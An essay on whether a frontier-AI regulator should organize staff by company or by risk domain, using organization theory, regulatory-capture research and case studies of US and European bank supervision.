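# Organizing AI Regulator Staff by Company or by Risk Domain

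## The choice between company teams and risk-domain teams

A regulator that oversees a few large companies has to decide how to divide its staff. Bank, nuclear, drug and aviation regulators have long faced this decision. Public bodies now face it too in overseeing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The dangers governments associate with these models fall into separate subjects: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control, which means a model acting against the wishes of the people who run it.

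The regulator can form a company team for each developer, whose members work only on that firm and are responsible for everything the regulator needs to know about it. Or it can form risk-domain teams, each of which examines one type of risk, such as cyber or biological risk, at every developer. A mixed structure, which management writers call a matrix, has both kinds of team, and a specialist in it may report to two managers.

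The choice is hard for frontier AI because there are few enough firms for each to have its own team, but the risks differ enough to need different experts, who are scarce. Wills notes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that agencies must compete with the industry for these experts, often without matching its salaries. One proposed US framework would have CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, evaluate each frontier model before release, but would let the developer release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that such a rule constrains developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows.

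### One check under three structures

Suppose a developer tells the regulator that its newest model will not help users break into computer systems. The safeguards behind that claim might include training the model to refuse, filters that scan requests and answers, and employees who close abusive accounts. To learn whether these safeguards work, the regulator needs an evaluation, a test in which someone tries hard to get attack code out of the model. It also needs an examination, an inspection of the company's conduct in which inspectors find out whether the filters run for every customer, who reads the alerts, and what managers did the last time the filters failed.

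With company teams, a member of that developer's team does the check and reports to the team's head. The same person may have looked at the firm's biological safeguards a month earlier, and may know that the engineer in charge of the filters has been asking for more staff. The result goes into the developer's file with everything else the regulator knows about the firm. The team head considers it alongside the rest of the file and decides whether to ask for a repair, investigate further or recommend a penalty. The weakness of this arrangement is that the team may have nobody who is good at attacking models, in which case the regulator learns little from a pass.

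With risk-domain teams, a cyber specialist does the check and reports to the head of cyber. She tried the same attacks on a rival's model in the spring, so she can tell whether this one is unusually easy to break. Her result goes into a cyber file with an entry for each developer, and the head of cyber decides what happens next. A colleague in the biological team may find that the same company's filters fail on biological risks too. Unless somebody puts the two files together, the regulator will treat these as separate, modest findings and miss the more serious problem that the company neglects its filters.

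In a mixed structure, a company lead asks for the check and keeps the developer's file. The cyber team lends the specialist, whose own manager sets the method and judges the quality of the work. Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has worked in roughly this way. According to OSFI's *Audit of Supervisory Processes*, lead supervision teams managed the relationship with each big bank and did the core supervisory work, with support from separate specialist teams. A regulator with this structure must also decide who has the final say if the company lead wants to give the developer another month and the head of cyber wants to act now, because the specialist's two reporting lines do not settle it.

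### Four separate choices

A regulator can choose separately how to group its staff, where they work, how long they stay with one firm, and who decides on enforcement. A company team therefore doesn't have to include an inspector stationed at the plant, although people often picture one.

A resident inspector or examiner works for the regulator but is normally based at the regulated firm, like the examiners US bank regulators place inside large banks. Advocates of doing this for AI tend to combine residence with a company team. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for instance, imagines a standing team of ten to twelve examiners at one AI company. But a company team can also work from the regulator's offices, reading documents and visiting when needed, and a cyber specialist could have a desk at a developer and still report to the head of cyber.

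How long staff stay assigned to one company is also a separate choice from how teams are organized. Under rotation, the regulator moves staff to a different company after a fixed number of years. If one regulator with company teams moves staff every three years and another leaves them in place for fifteen, there is little reason to expect the two to act alike.

Wills describes supervision as combining access to a company's private information with discretion to act on it. Different people can hold each. A resident supervisor may see nearly all of a company's information but have to pass findings to a headquarters panel that makes the decisions and has never met the company's managers. So if a company team with power over penalties becomes lenient, the cause may be that its staff are grouped by company or that they control penalties, and the two problems have different remedies.

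People sometimes also confuse the choice of team structure with the question of what the law should cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes should cover large AI developers as companies instead of covering particular models or uses. A regulator could enforce such a statute with either kind of team.

### Grouping in organization theory

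This is an old problem in public administration. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) compared two plans for a nursing service. In one, each nurse does all the nursing in a district. In the other, different nurses handle school examinations, visits to schoolchildren's homes, and tuberculosis. Administrators were advised to specialize, but Simon objected that both plans do so, one by place and the other by function, so the advice doesn't help choose between them. Administrators of the time recognized four bases for grouping workers: purpose, process, clientele, and place. Simon argued that an organization that picks one basis at a given level gives up the advantages of the other three at that level. A company team groups staff by clientele, while a risk-domain team comes closest to grouping them by process, which keeps all the engineers or all the physicians in one department.

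In 1937, the administrative theorist Luther Gulick warned that having two bosses brings "confusion, inefficiency and irresponsibility". Simon agreed that some confusion would follow, but thought it might be worth accepting to get more expertise into decisions, and he complained that nobody had published evidence either way. He then considered a softer rule that lets a worker take direction from several people but names one to obey when they conflict. His example was a police training officer who gets guidance from the city's training officer but answers to the police chief. When the two disagree, knowledge of police work prevails over knowledge of training. Likewise, if a cyber specialist were on loan to a company lead, knowledge of the company would prevail over knowledge of cyber risk in a disagreement. Georgiou's *A Blast at the Past* finds Simon's argumentation against Gulick flawed and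 misleading.

Economists later tried to work out when each grouping pays. Besanko, Régibeau and Rockett (2000), in *A Multi-Task Principal-Agent Approach to Organizational Form*, modelled a firm with two products, two functions and two managers. Each manager can take one product, with both functions, or one function, for both products. The profit of product 1 is

π₁ = β₁x₁ + γ₁y₁ + θβ₂x₂ + ξγ₂y₂

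where x and y are the efforts that managers put into the two functions for each product, and β and γ measure how much those efforts add. The terms θ and ξ, which run from 0 to 1, measure spillover: how far work done for product 2 also helps product 1.

In a regulator, the products correspond to developers and the functions to risk domains. Then x₁ is cyber work on the first developer, and θ is the extent to which cyber work on the second developer helps with the first. A method for breaking one AI model's safeguards often helps an examiner break the next one's, which would make θ large, and large spillovers favour grouping by function, which here means risk-domain teams. Grouping by product, which here means company teams, tends to do better in the model when the functions are complementary, meaning that they have to fit together for a product to succeed. The regulator's equivalent is a developer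 whose cyber, biological and control safeguards all depend on the same few engineers and the same budget.

The model's third result is that grouping by product is better when everything is symmetrical and there are no spillovers, because the firm can measure each product's profit but not what each function contributed to it. This applies poorly to a regulator, which has no profit figure for either kind of team. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that reviews how countries supervise finance, asked authorities how they knew whether tougher supervision of big banks was changing the banks' behaviour. All of them found this hard to assess, according to its *Thematic Review on Supervisory Approaches to SIBs* (systemically important banks). The third result therefore gives little support to company teams, but the arguments from spillover and fit still apply.

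Comparison is more complicated than it looks, because a regulator has two things to compare: the firms, and its own staff. Maskin, Qian and Xu (1997), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form*, deal with staff. They contrast the old Ford Motor Company, with its departments for production, sales and purchasing, with General Motors and its self-contained divisions such as Chevrolet and Pontiac. Departments like Ford's gain from scale. Divisions like GM's are easier to judge against each other, since their heads do similar jobs and meet similar luck. In the simplest version of the model a manager's result is effort plus luck, e + ε, and the head of the organization sees only the sum. Self-contained units allow better incentives when

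Var(ε_A | ε_B) < Var(ε₁ | ε₂)

that is, when less unexplained luck remains in division A's result after a look at division B's than remains in department 1's after a look at department 2's. Data from 520 Chinese state-owned enterprises fitted that pattern, with regions in the place of divisions and industries in the place of departments.

Company teams make a regulator's staff easier to compare, while risk-domain teams make the firms easier to compare, which is usually what the public cares about. A director can compare the heads of two company teams more fairly than the head of cyber and the head of biology. The banks in the FSB's review valued an outside view of their risks, and the FSB adds that supervisors see a range of practices across the financial system and can pass on the best of them. A specialist who visits every developer gets that view directly, but a company team has to get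 it from others.

The specialists lose the whole picture of the firm. Toronto Centre's *Organizational Alternatives for Supervisors* (2016), a guide for financial regulators, describes this trade-off between agencies. When each agency supervises one kind of business activity, treatment is consistent and technical skill builds up, but it may be difficult for any of a firm's several supervisors to form an overview of its risks. According to the guide, merging the agencies does not remove the problem, because their staff must then communicate between divisions, which can be just as challenging.

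### Capture

None of this theory accounts for staff who come to share the company's point of view. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator puts the interests of the firms it oversees above those of the public. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) distinguishes two kinds. Material capture works through self-interest, in the form of bribes, an agency's dependence on industry money, or an official's hope of a better-paid job at a firm. Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and personal relationships, and can occur without any of those material incentives. Officials influenced in this way may sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

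Kwak describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new US consumer finance bureau to a large financial institution. An executive mistook someone in the room for a member of the visiting team. The person, who worked for the bank's own regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak links the remark to regulators' practice of placing staff on site at large institutions.

Kwak draws mostly on research from outside regulation. Swiss officer trainees randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. Supermarket cashiers' pace depended on the colleagues who could watch them from behind, but only where their shifts overlapped a good deal. Company teams also involve group assignment and repeated contact, so it is reasonable to apply these findings to examiners, though doing so is an extrapolation. Kwak doubts that anyone can prove cultural capture in a given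 regulatory decision, because officials always have other reasons for what they believe, and he conceded this again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). He also grants that close relationships may help regulators get information, so the contact that informs a company team also puts its judgement at risk.

Risk-domain teams can also come to share the outlook of the people they regulate, a risk that discussions of resident inspectors tend to neglect. Kwak describes financial regulators who could not follow the mathematics of new risk models. They had to weigh those models, which famous economists backed, against an older theory that everyone knew to be wrong. A cyber specialist may share training, friends and professional heroes with the security staff at every developer. Comparing one firm with another would not reveal this kind of drift, because it would be towards the outlook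 of the industry as a whole.

Regulators have several defences against capture. Rotating staff breaks up their relationships with a firm but loses the knowledge that went with them. A cooling-off period is a set time during which former staff cannot work for a firm they oversaw, or a firm's former employees cannot oversee it. It targets material capture, but Kwak expects that tighter limits on moves between agency and industry would also weaken the sense of belonging to one group. A horizontal review examines one question at several firms at once, so that a company team's judgement of its own firm can be compared with findings at others. None of these measures closes the gap in pay and expertise between agency and industry, which Wills regards as a particular source of capture risk in AI.

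### What the older cases can test

If these arguments hold, company teams are likely to know their firms better, hear of trouble earlier and catch problems that appear only when several subjects are examined together. They are also likely to drift towards the firm's view, especially with long service and daily contact, and two company teams will probably sometimes treat the same fault differently. Risk-domain teams are likely to notice sooner when one firm lags behind the rest, but to miss problems that don't fit within one subject. A mixed structure would probably gain some of both kinds of knowledge but make decisions more slowly, with disputes settled by whichever manager has final authority.

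Drift will be the hardest of these to establish. If an inspector reports fewer faults at a firm each year, the inspector may have grown lenient or the firm may have fixed the faults. A new inspector who reports more faults may be noticing problems the previous one had come to overlook, or may not yet know which oddities are harmless. The most useful evidence comes from regulators that changed inspectors for reasons unrelated to the firm's condition.

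## Resident examiners at large US banks

US regulators have kept company teams at the largest banks for decades, and auditors, journalists and the regulators themselves have studied the teams' failures closely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the large banks that failed in 2007–2009. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2019), supervisors had found underlying risks at those banks but did not always act on them. Company teams are supposed to know their firms well, and these teams often did, so the question is why they did not act on that knowledge more often.

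The two most relevant agencies are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the Treasury that supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve, which supervises the holding companies that own them. A group such as JPMorgan Chase therefore has a team of examiners from each.

### A year on a bank team

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) reports that in March 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for the 20 banks in its large-bank programme, or an average of 36 per bank. An examiner-in-charge heads each bank's team. Smaller groups on the team cover particular risks, such as capital markets or consumer compliance, so each company team has its own specialists. Other specialists, called lead experts, work across several banks.

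The team starts each year with a plan, which the OCC calls a supervisory strategy. The examiner-in-charge drafts it from the bank's ratings, its past problems and the state of the economy, and more senior staff and the lead experts review it. Federal law requires a full on-site examination at least every 12 months. The team meets this requirement through a series of targeted examinations, each on one product, function or risk. Between examinations, it meets the bank's managers and monitors the bank's condition, and it can change the plan if it finds something worrying.

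At the end of a targeted examination, the lead examiner combines colleagues' findings into an internal memorandum, which other staff review before the OCC sends the bank a supervisory letter. If the examiners found a significant weakness, the letter includes a Matter Requiring Attention, which must go to the bank's board as well as its managers. For the worst problems, the OCC can take formal enforcement action, such as a cease-and-desist order. Examiners also rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

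The OCC publishes formal enforcement actions but keeps ratings and Matters Requiring Attention confidential. Confidentiality probably makes bankers more open with examiners, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to spot a lenient team. Bankers still care about the findings, and OCC officials and some examiners told GAO that bankers may earn bonuses for avoiding them.

The Federal Reserve's teams follow a similar cycle. In 2014, the team at each of the largest bank holding companies had 15 to 20 people, according to *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout, Hirtle and colleagues, 2017). Much of their work is continuous monitoring, which means reading the firm's internal reports and asking its managers questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" If an answer is unsatisfying, the team can do what the Fed calls a "deeper dive" into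 the issue. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) notes that a deeper dive requires less documentation than an examination and can help the team decide whether to open one.

The OCC and the Federal Reserve have differed in where examiners work and who approves their conclusions. The OCC had 517 examiners inside large banks in 2017, about 65% of its large-bank examiners, according to American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site*. The New York Fed had about 200 examiners inside banks but had started an effort to move most of them to its own offices. At the OCC, the examiner-in-charge approves the findings and signs the letter to the bank. At the Fed, the company team recommends a rating, and a committee of senior officials from Washington and the regional Reserve Banks approves it. The Fed set up this system in 2010, after the financial crisis and a harsh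 private assessment of its New York staff.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what had gone wrong in its supervision before the crisis. He interviewed dozens of employees on the understanding that the results would stay secret. The biggest obstacle he found was the organization's own culture, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, whose push for consensus too often watered down the examiners' findings.

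According to American Banker's account of Beim's 2009 report, which later became public, examiners based inside a bank needed to get along with its staff, and many thought that "a non-confrontational style" made their work easier. Beim found "excessive deference" to the banks and a reluctance to press them to change. In 2014 he told Congress that the New York Fed had suffered from weak regulatory capture, by which he meant that its deference to the firms kept it from enforcing its requirements strictly.

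Closeness to the banks explains part of this, because an examiner who needs a banker's help to understand a trading desk has a reason to stay on good terms with that banker. But the bosses who diluted findings worked for the Fed, so working from a government building would not have protected examiners from them. Beim recommended hiring experts who were not afraid to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

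One of the experts the New York Fed hired was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked on compliance at private banks. She joined the Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011, examined how Goldman handled conflicts of interest, and concluded that it had no adequate firm-wide policy. Michael Silva, who led the team, disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. Segarra sued, claiming the Fed had fired her for refusing to withdraw negative findings. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed the suit.

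She had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014. In one, the team discusses a deal in which Goldman would make the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalized by holding shares for it. Silva considered the deal "legal but shady". After the team met Goldman and asked some questions, one examiner worried that pushing too hard might discourage the bank from telling them about such deals in future. Beim had described the same reasoning three years earlier.

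The recordings cover one bank over a few months, and Segarra, who made them, was in a dispute with her employer. They also do not settle the argument over whether Goldman's written rules on conflicts amounted to a policy for the whole firm. The case is still useful for choosing between team structures, because Segarra was a specialist in legal risk and Silva was the company lead. The Fed had added a specialist to a company team without giving her any protection in a disagreement, and Silva's view prevailed, so a shortage of expertise cannot have been the main problem in this case.

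### JPMorgan's trading losses

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which mainly invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. Rival traders called the man placing them the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at the bank.

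*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) describes the information those examiners had. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, and it broke the bank's risk limits more than 330 times between January and April. The bank's routine reports to the OCC showed breaches, but examiners did not investigate them. They also did not notice when some of the Chief Investment Office's reports stopped coming, or question a new model that cut the office's estimated potential losses by about half, and they learned from the press how big the trades were.

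The bank made the examiners' work harder by leaving portfolio figures out of reports and answering questions with general assurances. Bankers had also resisted earlier criticism. After a 2010 examination, the head of the Chief Investment Office told the OCC's examiners that senior managers already understood her investment decisions and that she had little need for more controls.

Having sixty-five examiners on site therefore did not guarantee that the OCC knew what was happening, partly because the bank still chose what to report. The OCC had the legal power to demand the missing figures, so a lack of authority does little to explain the failure. Deference after the 2010 argument may have contributed, but inattention and a lack of technical skill explain more. The bank's investment office held about $350 billion in mostly safe securities, so it seemed an unlikely place for a huge gamble,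 and it takes a specialist to see why a new risk model produces a suspiciously low number.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that staff on a cross-bank, or "horizontal", review had recommended a full examination of the same office in 2009. The New York Fed never discussed the recommendation with the OCC, the office's main supervisor. The inspector general also found that the Fed's JPMorgan team lost knowledge of the firm when staff turned over in a 2011 reorganization. The specialists who compared banks had picked out the right office, but their advice had no effect because nobody passed it to the company team that could use it.

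### Wells Fargo's false accounts

Examiners did not need mathematics to understand the misconduct at Wells Fargo. The bank set aggressive sales targets for its branch staff, and thousands of employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, including $35 million to the OCC. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practice.

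The OCC's own *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found that examiners had known of the sales practices problem for more than six years. In January 2010 the examiner-in-charge asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch business, about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming the bank's incentive plans. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints and that the bank then investigated them. The review found no sign that OCC staff had looked into the root cause of the complaints or made the bank do so. Since 2005, reports to the bank's board had shown that sales violations were a leading subject of calls to its ethics line. The review concluded that the OCC had failed to act in time on problems that both it and the bank had identified.

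The OCC had the authority to act, and any competent examiner could have asked for a sample of the 700 cases, but the OCC failed to follow up. Accepting a senior executive's reassurance so readily looks like the deference Beim described, though a heavy workload or a belief that branch sales could not endanger such a large bank would have led to the same inaction. As Kwak warned, nobody can prove cultural capture in a particular decision.

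A risk-domain team would have had one clear advantage, because a consumer specialist with complaint figures from ten banks could have seen whether 700 complaints was a lot. The OCC made that comparison only after the scandal, when it reviewed sales practices at more than 40 banks.

### The plan to move examiners out

Thomas Curry, who became head of the OCC in 2012, asked a group of foreign supervisors to review how it oversaw large banks. In December 2013 they recommended that the OCC relocate examiners who worked on site at the biggest banks, as American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* reported. They also questioned the OCC's official goal of helping national banks compete with other financial firms. The OCC dropped that goal from its vision statement.

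Curry planned to leave a few examiners in each bank and move the rest into regional teams that would look for risks common to several banks. The examiners who moved would have changed offices, and many would also have stopped working on a single company.

Neither change went far. The OCC said in December 2016 that it had addressed all the reviewers' recommendations. But the number of examiners inside banks rose from 430 in 2015 to 517 in 2017, and their share of the large-bank staff stayed at about 65%. In December 2017 Joseph Otting, a former banker in his second week as head of the OCC, cancelled the move as impractical. The agency cited the price of office space in Manhattan and the time examiners would lose travelling to and from the banks. Otting argued that other measures, such as rotation, already protected against capture. Senate Democrats, including Sherrod Brown and Elizabeth Warren,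 objected that resident examiners would be more likely to sympathize with the executives they police, according to BloombergQuint's *Trump Watchdog's Reversal on Bank Oversight Ripped by Democrats*.

Keith Noreika, the acting head before Otting, doubted that working inside a bank leads to capture. He had dealt with examiners as a lawyer for banks and remembered their offices as "entirely sacred space". Bankers were not allowed to eat lunch with them, he told American Banker. A lunch ban addresses friendship, but Beim worried that examiners needed bankers' cooperation to do their work, and they need it just as much after they move out of the bank.

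The New York Fed's relocation was slow too. Officials told GAO in 2017 that Reserve Banks were increasingly moving staff off site, partly to reduce cultural capture, but a person familiar with the New York plan told American Banker that only a few people had moved. As a result, US banking never offered a clear comparison between resident and non-resident teams, and arguments on both sides still rely mostly on anecdotes.

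Since then, the OCC's largest structural changes have concerned how it groups banks by size. In April 2025 it merged its units for large, midsize and community banks, saying this would let them share expertise more easily, according to American Banker's *OCC combines supervision into single unit*. Five months later, the OCC (2025) announced that from 1 October it would again have three units, for large and global institutions, regional and midsize institutions, and community banks. The new structure also raised the thresholds for the toughest examinations, which could mean lighter oversight for some large regional banks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Some Large Regional Banks Face Lighter Touch in OCC Shake-Up* (2025). Otting's decision to keep examiners inside the biggest banks appears to stand.

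A separate proposal could matter more to those examiners' effectiveness. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to reserve Matters Requiring Attention mostly for problems that could cause a bank material financial harm and for violations of law. Under such a rule, an examiner who found a weak control early would have less power to make the bank fix it.

### Rotation and written records

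Otting had more confidence in rotation than the OCC's rules justified. The OCC required examiners-in-charge to move to another bank every five years, but it gave the leaders of the smaller groups within each team ten years and did not require them to leave the bank. Someone who had led the credit-risk group for ten years could take over asset management at the same bank for another ten, and GAO found that the OCC counted this as a rotation. The deputy comptrollers, who each oversee several banks, had no rotation requirement, although they had served for only about three and a half years on average. The Reserve Banks rotated the managers of their company teams every five years.

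The OCC also relied heavily on rotation to assess its own risk of capture. The only indicators it looked at were how much its examiners rotated and the tone of its press coverage. Neither would have revealed a team of examiners at Wells Fargo that knew about 700 complaints and did nothing.

GAO's auditors examined whether an outsider could reconstruct why a team had dropped a finding. They read the files of three large-bank examinations and interviewed 69 staff. In two of the examinations, examiners had proposed Matters Requiring Attention that never reached the bank, and neither file recorded how the team had decided to leave them out. OCC policy required teams to delete drafts, and only the last of one supervisory letter's nine versions survived.

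The auditors could not trace the bank's influence either. Almost half of the staff they interviewed said their teams went over findings with the bank in an informal meeting before the official one. Six said that what they heard there could change the findings. None of the three files contained minutes of any meeting with the bank. Banks also sometimes bypassed the team and took matters directly to OCC executives. Six of the 69 staff said that some executives passed these matters back to the examiner-in-charge, but others preferred to deal with the bank themselves and might not tell the team.

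Examiners can have innocent reasons to drop a finding. In one of the two files, the bank had begun to fix the problem and another regulator was planning to look at it. Bankers also correct real mistakes in draft findings. GAO did not accuse anyone of being captured, and with only three examinations it could not say how often teams gave way, but it showed that the OCC would have had difficulty finding out.

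The OCC replied that its contacts with banks were an essential part of supervision and had nothing to do with capture. It disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations and accepted only one outright, but GAO later reported that it had carried out seven. Since 2022, examiners have had to write down why a proposed Matter Requiring Attention was left out of the final letter. This reform takes little effort and would help with any team structure. The OCC still refuses to track the informal suggestions that examiners make to banks, and as of October 2024 it had not yet added a conflict-of-interest check to its process for staffing examinations.

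The Fed had trouble getting examiners to disagree openly. In 2016 its inspector general found that none of the four Reserve Banks supervising the largest firms gave examiners a formal way to report a dissenting view. In New York, how freely examiners could speak depended on their team's manager. Some managers encouraged debate, while others did not let staff speak to the firm without them. By 2017 the Fed required each company team to include a slide on internal disagreements in its annual assessment presentation, and was setting up a channel for dissent outside the chain of command. GAO's interviews that year suggested that the change was incomplete, as examiners in New York still said that the head of the team set the tone.

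These reforms give a specialist in Segarra's position somewhere to take a disagreement. They help less when a bank hides its losses, as JPMorgan did, or when a team fails to ask follow-up questions.

### Measured effects of closer attention

Famous failures are a biased sample because investigators rarely write reports on banks that examiners kept out of trouble. Economists who have tried to measure the average effect of supervision have found more support for close attention than the scandals suggest.

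Each Reserve Bank gives extra attention to the largest banks in its own district, and a bank of a given size may rank among the top five in one district but much lower in another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares top-five banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier profits, and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

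The method can't assess the largest banks, where this report most needs evidence. JPMorgan, for example, would be among the top five in any district, so there is no similar bank that gets less attention to compare it with. The results therefore come from smaller banks and may not hold for firms that can overwhelm a team with information.

In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a natural experiment among savings and loan associations, which are banks that specialize in home loans. In 1983, a regulator moved a district office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff left instead of moving, and the number of examinations dropped. Institutions in the district then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them later failed. Because the office did not move in response to the firms' behaviour,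 the results are not distorted by regulators' usual tendency to send more examiners to firms already in trouble.

The departing staff took their knowledge of local firms with them, so the damage may have come from lost familiarity as well as fewer visits. An effect of lost familiarity would favour company teams, but the study cannot separate it from the effect of fewer visits. Both studies show that cutting supervision is dangerous, which is a reason for caution about any remedy for capture that also reduces the time examiners spend on a firm. Neither study compares company teams with risk-domain teams, or resident examiners with visiting ones.

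Other research has reached similar conclusions. *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, an American Affairs essay on Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta's history of US bank supervision, describes evidence that supervisors are usually good at spotting problem banks before they fail. One study found that healthy banks under stricter supervision improved their operations and made more loans to small businesses. In countries with weak legal institutions, however, stronger supervision has been associated with more lending to politically connected companies. For examiners' discretion to do good, someone must be able to check how they use it.

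### Moves between banks and regulators

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used public CVs to follow the careers of federal and state bank regulators. They found that more regulators moved to private jobs in periods of intense enforcement. This counts against a version of the common suspicion that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should leave for the industry when enforcement is weak.

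They suggest that banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when enforcement is tough. If so, an ambitious examiner gains by being expert and demanding, but regulators would also profit from making the rules complicated. The study tracks large flows of people, so it cannot rule out that particular examiners did favours for a future employer. It does suggest that such favours do not drive most job moves.

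The regulators could not settle the matter from their own records. GAO counted 198 examiners who left the Fed's programme for the largest firms between 2011 and mid-2016. At least 80 went to the financial industry, 37 of them to a firm in the programme. The Reserve Banks could not say where another 71 had gone. The OCC is supposed to review the recent work of any examiner who leaves for a bank they have just examined. GAO found three cases from 2015 to 2017 in which it had not, although the employees had worked on matters involving their new employer within the previous year.

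US law also imposes a cooling-off period. Senior examiners who spent at least two of their last twelve months in charge of a bank's supervision may not work for that bank for a year after leaving. In 2016 the Fed extended this rule to more senior staff on each company team, but not to the leaders of horizontal examinations, who may learn confidential information about several competing banks and could go to work for any of them immediately.

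## Cross-bank reviews and team handovers at the Fed and in Europe

In 2009, cross-bank reviewers' advice about JPMorgan's investment office went unheeded. That same year, the Federal Reserve also ran a cross-bank exercise and published the results, which made them hard to overlook. Both the Fed and the European Central Bank (ECB) later created permanent bodies that compare banks and check the work of company teams.

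### The 2009 stress test

By early 2009, investors doubted that all the biggest US banks would survive the recession, and outsiders could not tell which were in trouble. Each company team had its own view of its bank, but the teams might have disagreed about what counted as a severe recession. In February, the Fed and the other federal bank regulators began testing the 19 largest bank holding companies, all those with more than $100 billion in assets, against the same assumptions.

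The regulators first set out two economic scenarios for 2009 and 2010. In the harsher one, which determined how much capital each bank needed, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell by 22% that year, and unemployment passed 10% in 2010. Each bank then estimated its losses and earnings under both scenarios. To limit wishful thinking, the regulators supplied a range of likely loss rates for each type of loan. The range for credit cards in the harsher scenario was 18–20% over two years. A bank could go outside the range if it had evidence that its loans were different.

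More than 150 supervisors, economists and other specialists then went through the banks' estimates. Some groups compared one type of asset across all the banks, while others concentrated on a single bank, with help from examiners who knew it. The regulators adjusted estimates they found unconvincing and worked out how much capital each bank would have left. In simplified form:

capital at end of 2010 = capital at end of 2008 + earnings before losses − losses

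A bank needed common equity (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first) equal to at least 4% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. It also needed at least 6% on a broader measure of capital.

In May the regulators published the results for each bank. They projected losses of about $600 billion across the group and told ten banks to add a total of $75 billion in capital. Confidence in the banks improved, though this can't all be credited to the test, because the Treasury had promised to provide capital to any of the 19 that could not raise it privately. The central specialists did get comparable answers to one question from 19 banks, which no company team could have done alone.

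The cross-bank reviews still relied on knowledge of individual banks. The estimates started from each bank's own data, and when a bank claimed its loans were unusually safe, somebody had to judge whether that was true.

### The Fed's committee for the largest banks

Such comparisons became routine through a committee that the Fed set up in 2010 to approve ratings for the largest firms. It was originally called the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee. It is now the GSIB Committee (short for "global systemically important banks") and oversees eight banks. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and Fed governor from 2009 to 2017, describes how it works in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). Senior supervisors from the regional Reserve Banks sit on the committee with Washington staff, including economists who study financial stability and foreign markets. Five lower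 committees, whose members include people from all eight company teams, coordinate the daily work.

The committee took over the final judgement from the local team, which still watches its bank all year but must now defend its conclusions to people who have seen seven other banks. Tarullo thinks the arrangement also makes it easier for supervisors to speak up, because they can raise a worry informally, sometimes before they have mentioned it to the bank. That would have helped staff at the New York Fed as Beim described it.

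Tarullo finds it hard to say how well the committee has worked. Staff who took part in recent years told him that it had become somewhat rigid. He also doubts that the Fed could extend the model to thousands of smaller banks, because the model requires many senior people with scarce skills.

The Fed used a lighter version for other banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Each bank had a company team, and the Fed held yearly horizontal reviews of capital, liquidity (a bank's ability to pay out cash at short notice) and cybersecurity. A central group discussed the ratings, but the regional Reserve Bank was formally responsible for them.

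### Joint teams at the European Central Bank

The ECB had a further reason to take judgement away from local supervisors, because governments had often wanted to protect national champions. Each country had supervised its own banks until November 2014, when the ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks. The ECB now directly supervises more than 100 banking groups, each with a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and staff from the national supervisors of the countries where the bank operates.

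An ECB coordinator leads the team and, as a rule, does not come from the bank's home country. Coordinators serve for three to five years and then move to another bank. National supervisors have their own sub-coordinators on the team, so local staff work for a national employer while taking direction from a coordinator in Frankfurt. This is the kind of mixed structure Gulick warned about, made more difficult because the two bosses work for different institutions.

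The ECB also separates each bank's joint team from the people who inspect the bank on site. The joint team decides what needs inspecting and requests an inspection. A separate group under its own head of mission does the fieldwork and writes the report, and the joint team then follows up with the bank. The inspectors don't depend on the bank's goodwill for the rest of the year, which removes one of the reasons for deference that Beim found in New York. But they may need time to learn what the joint team already knows.

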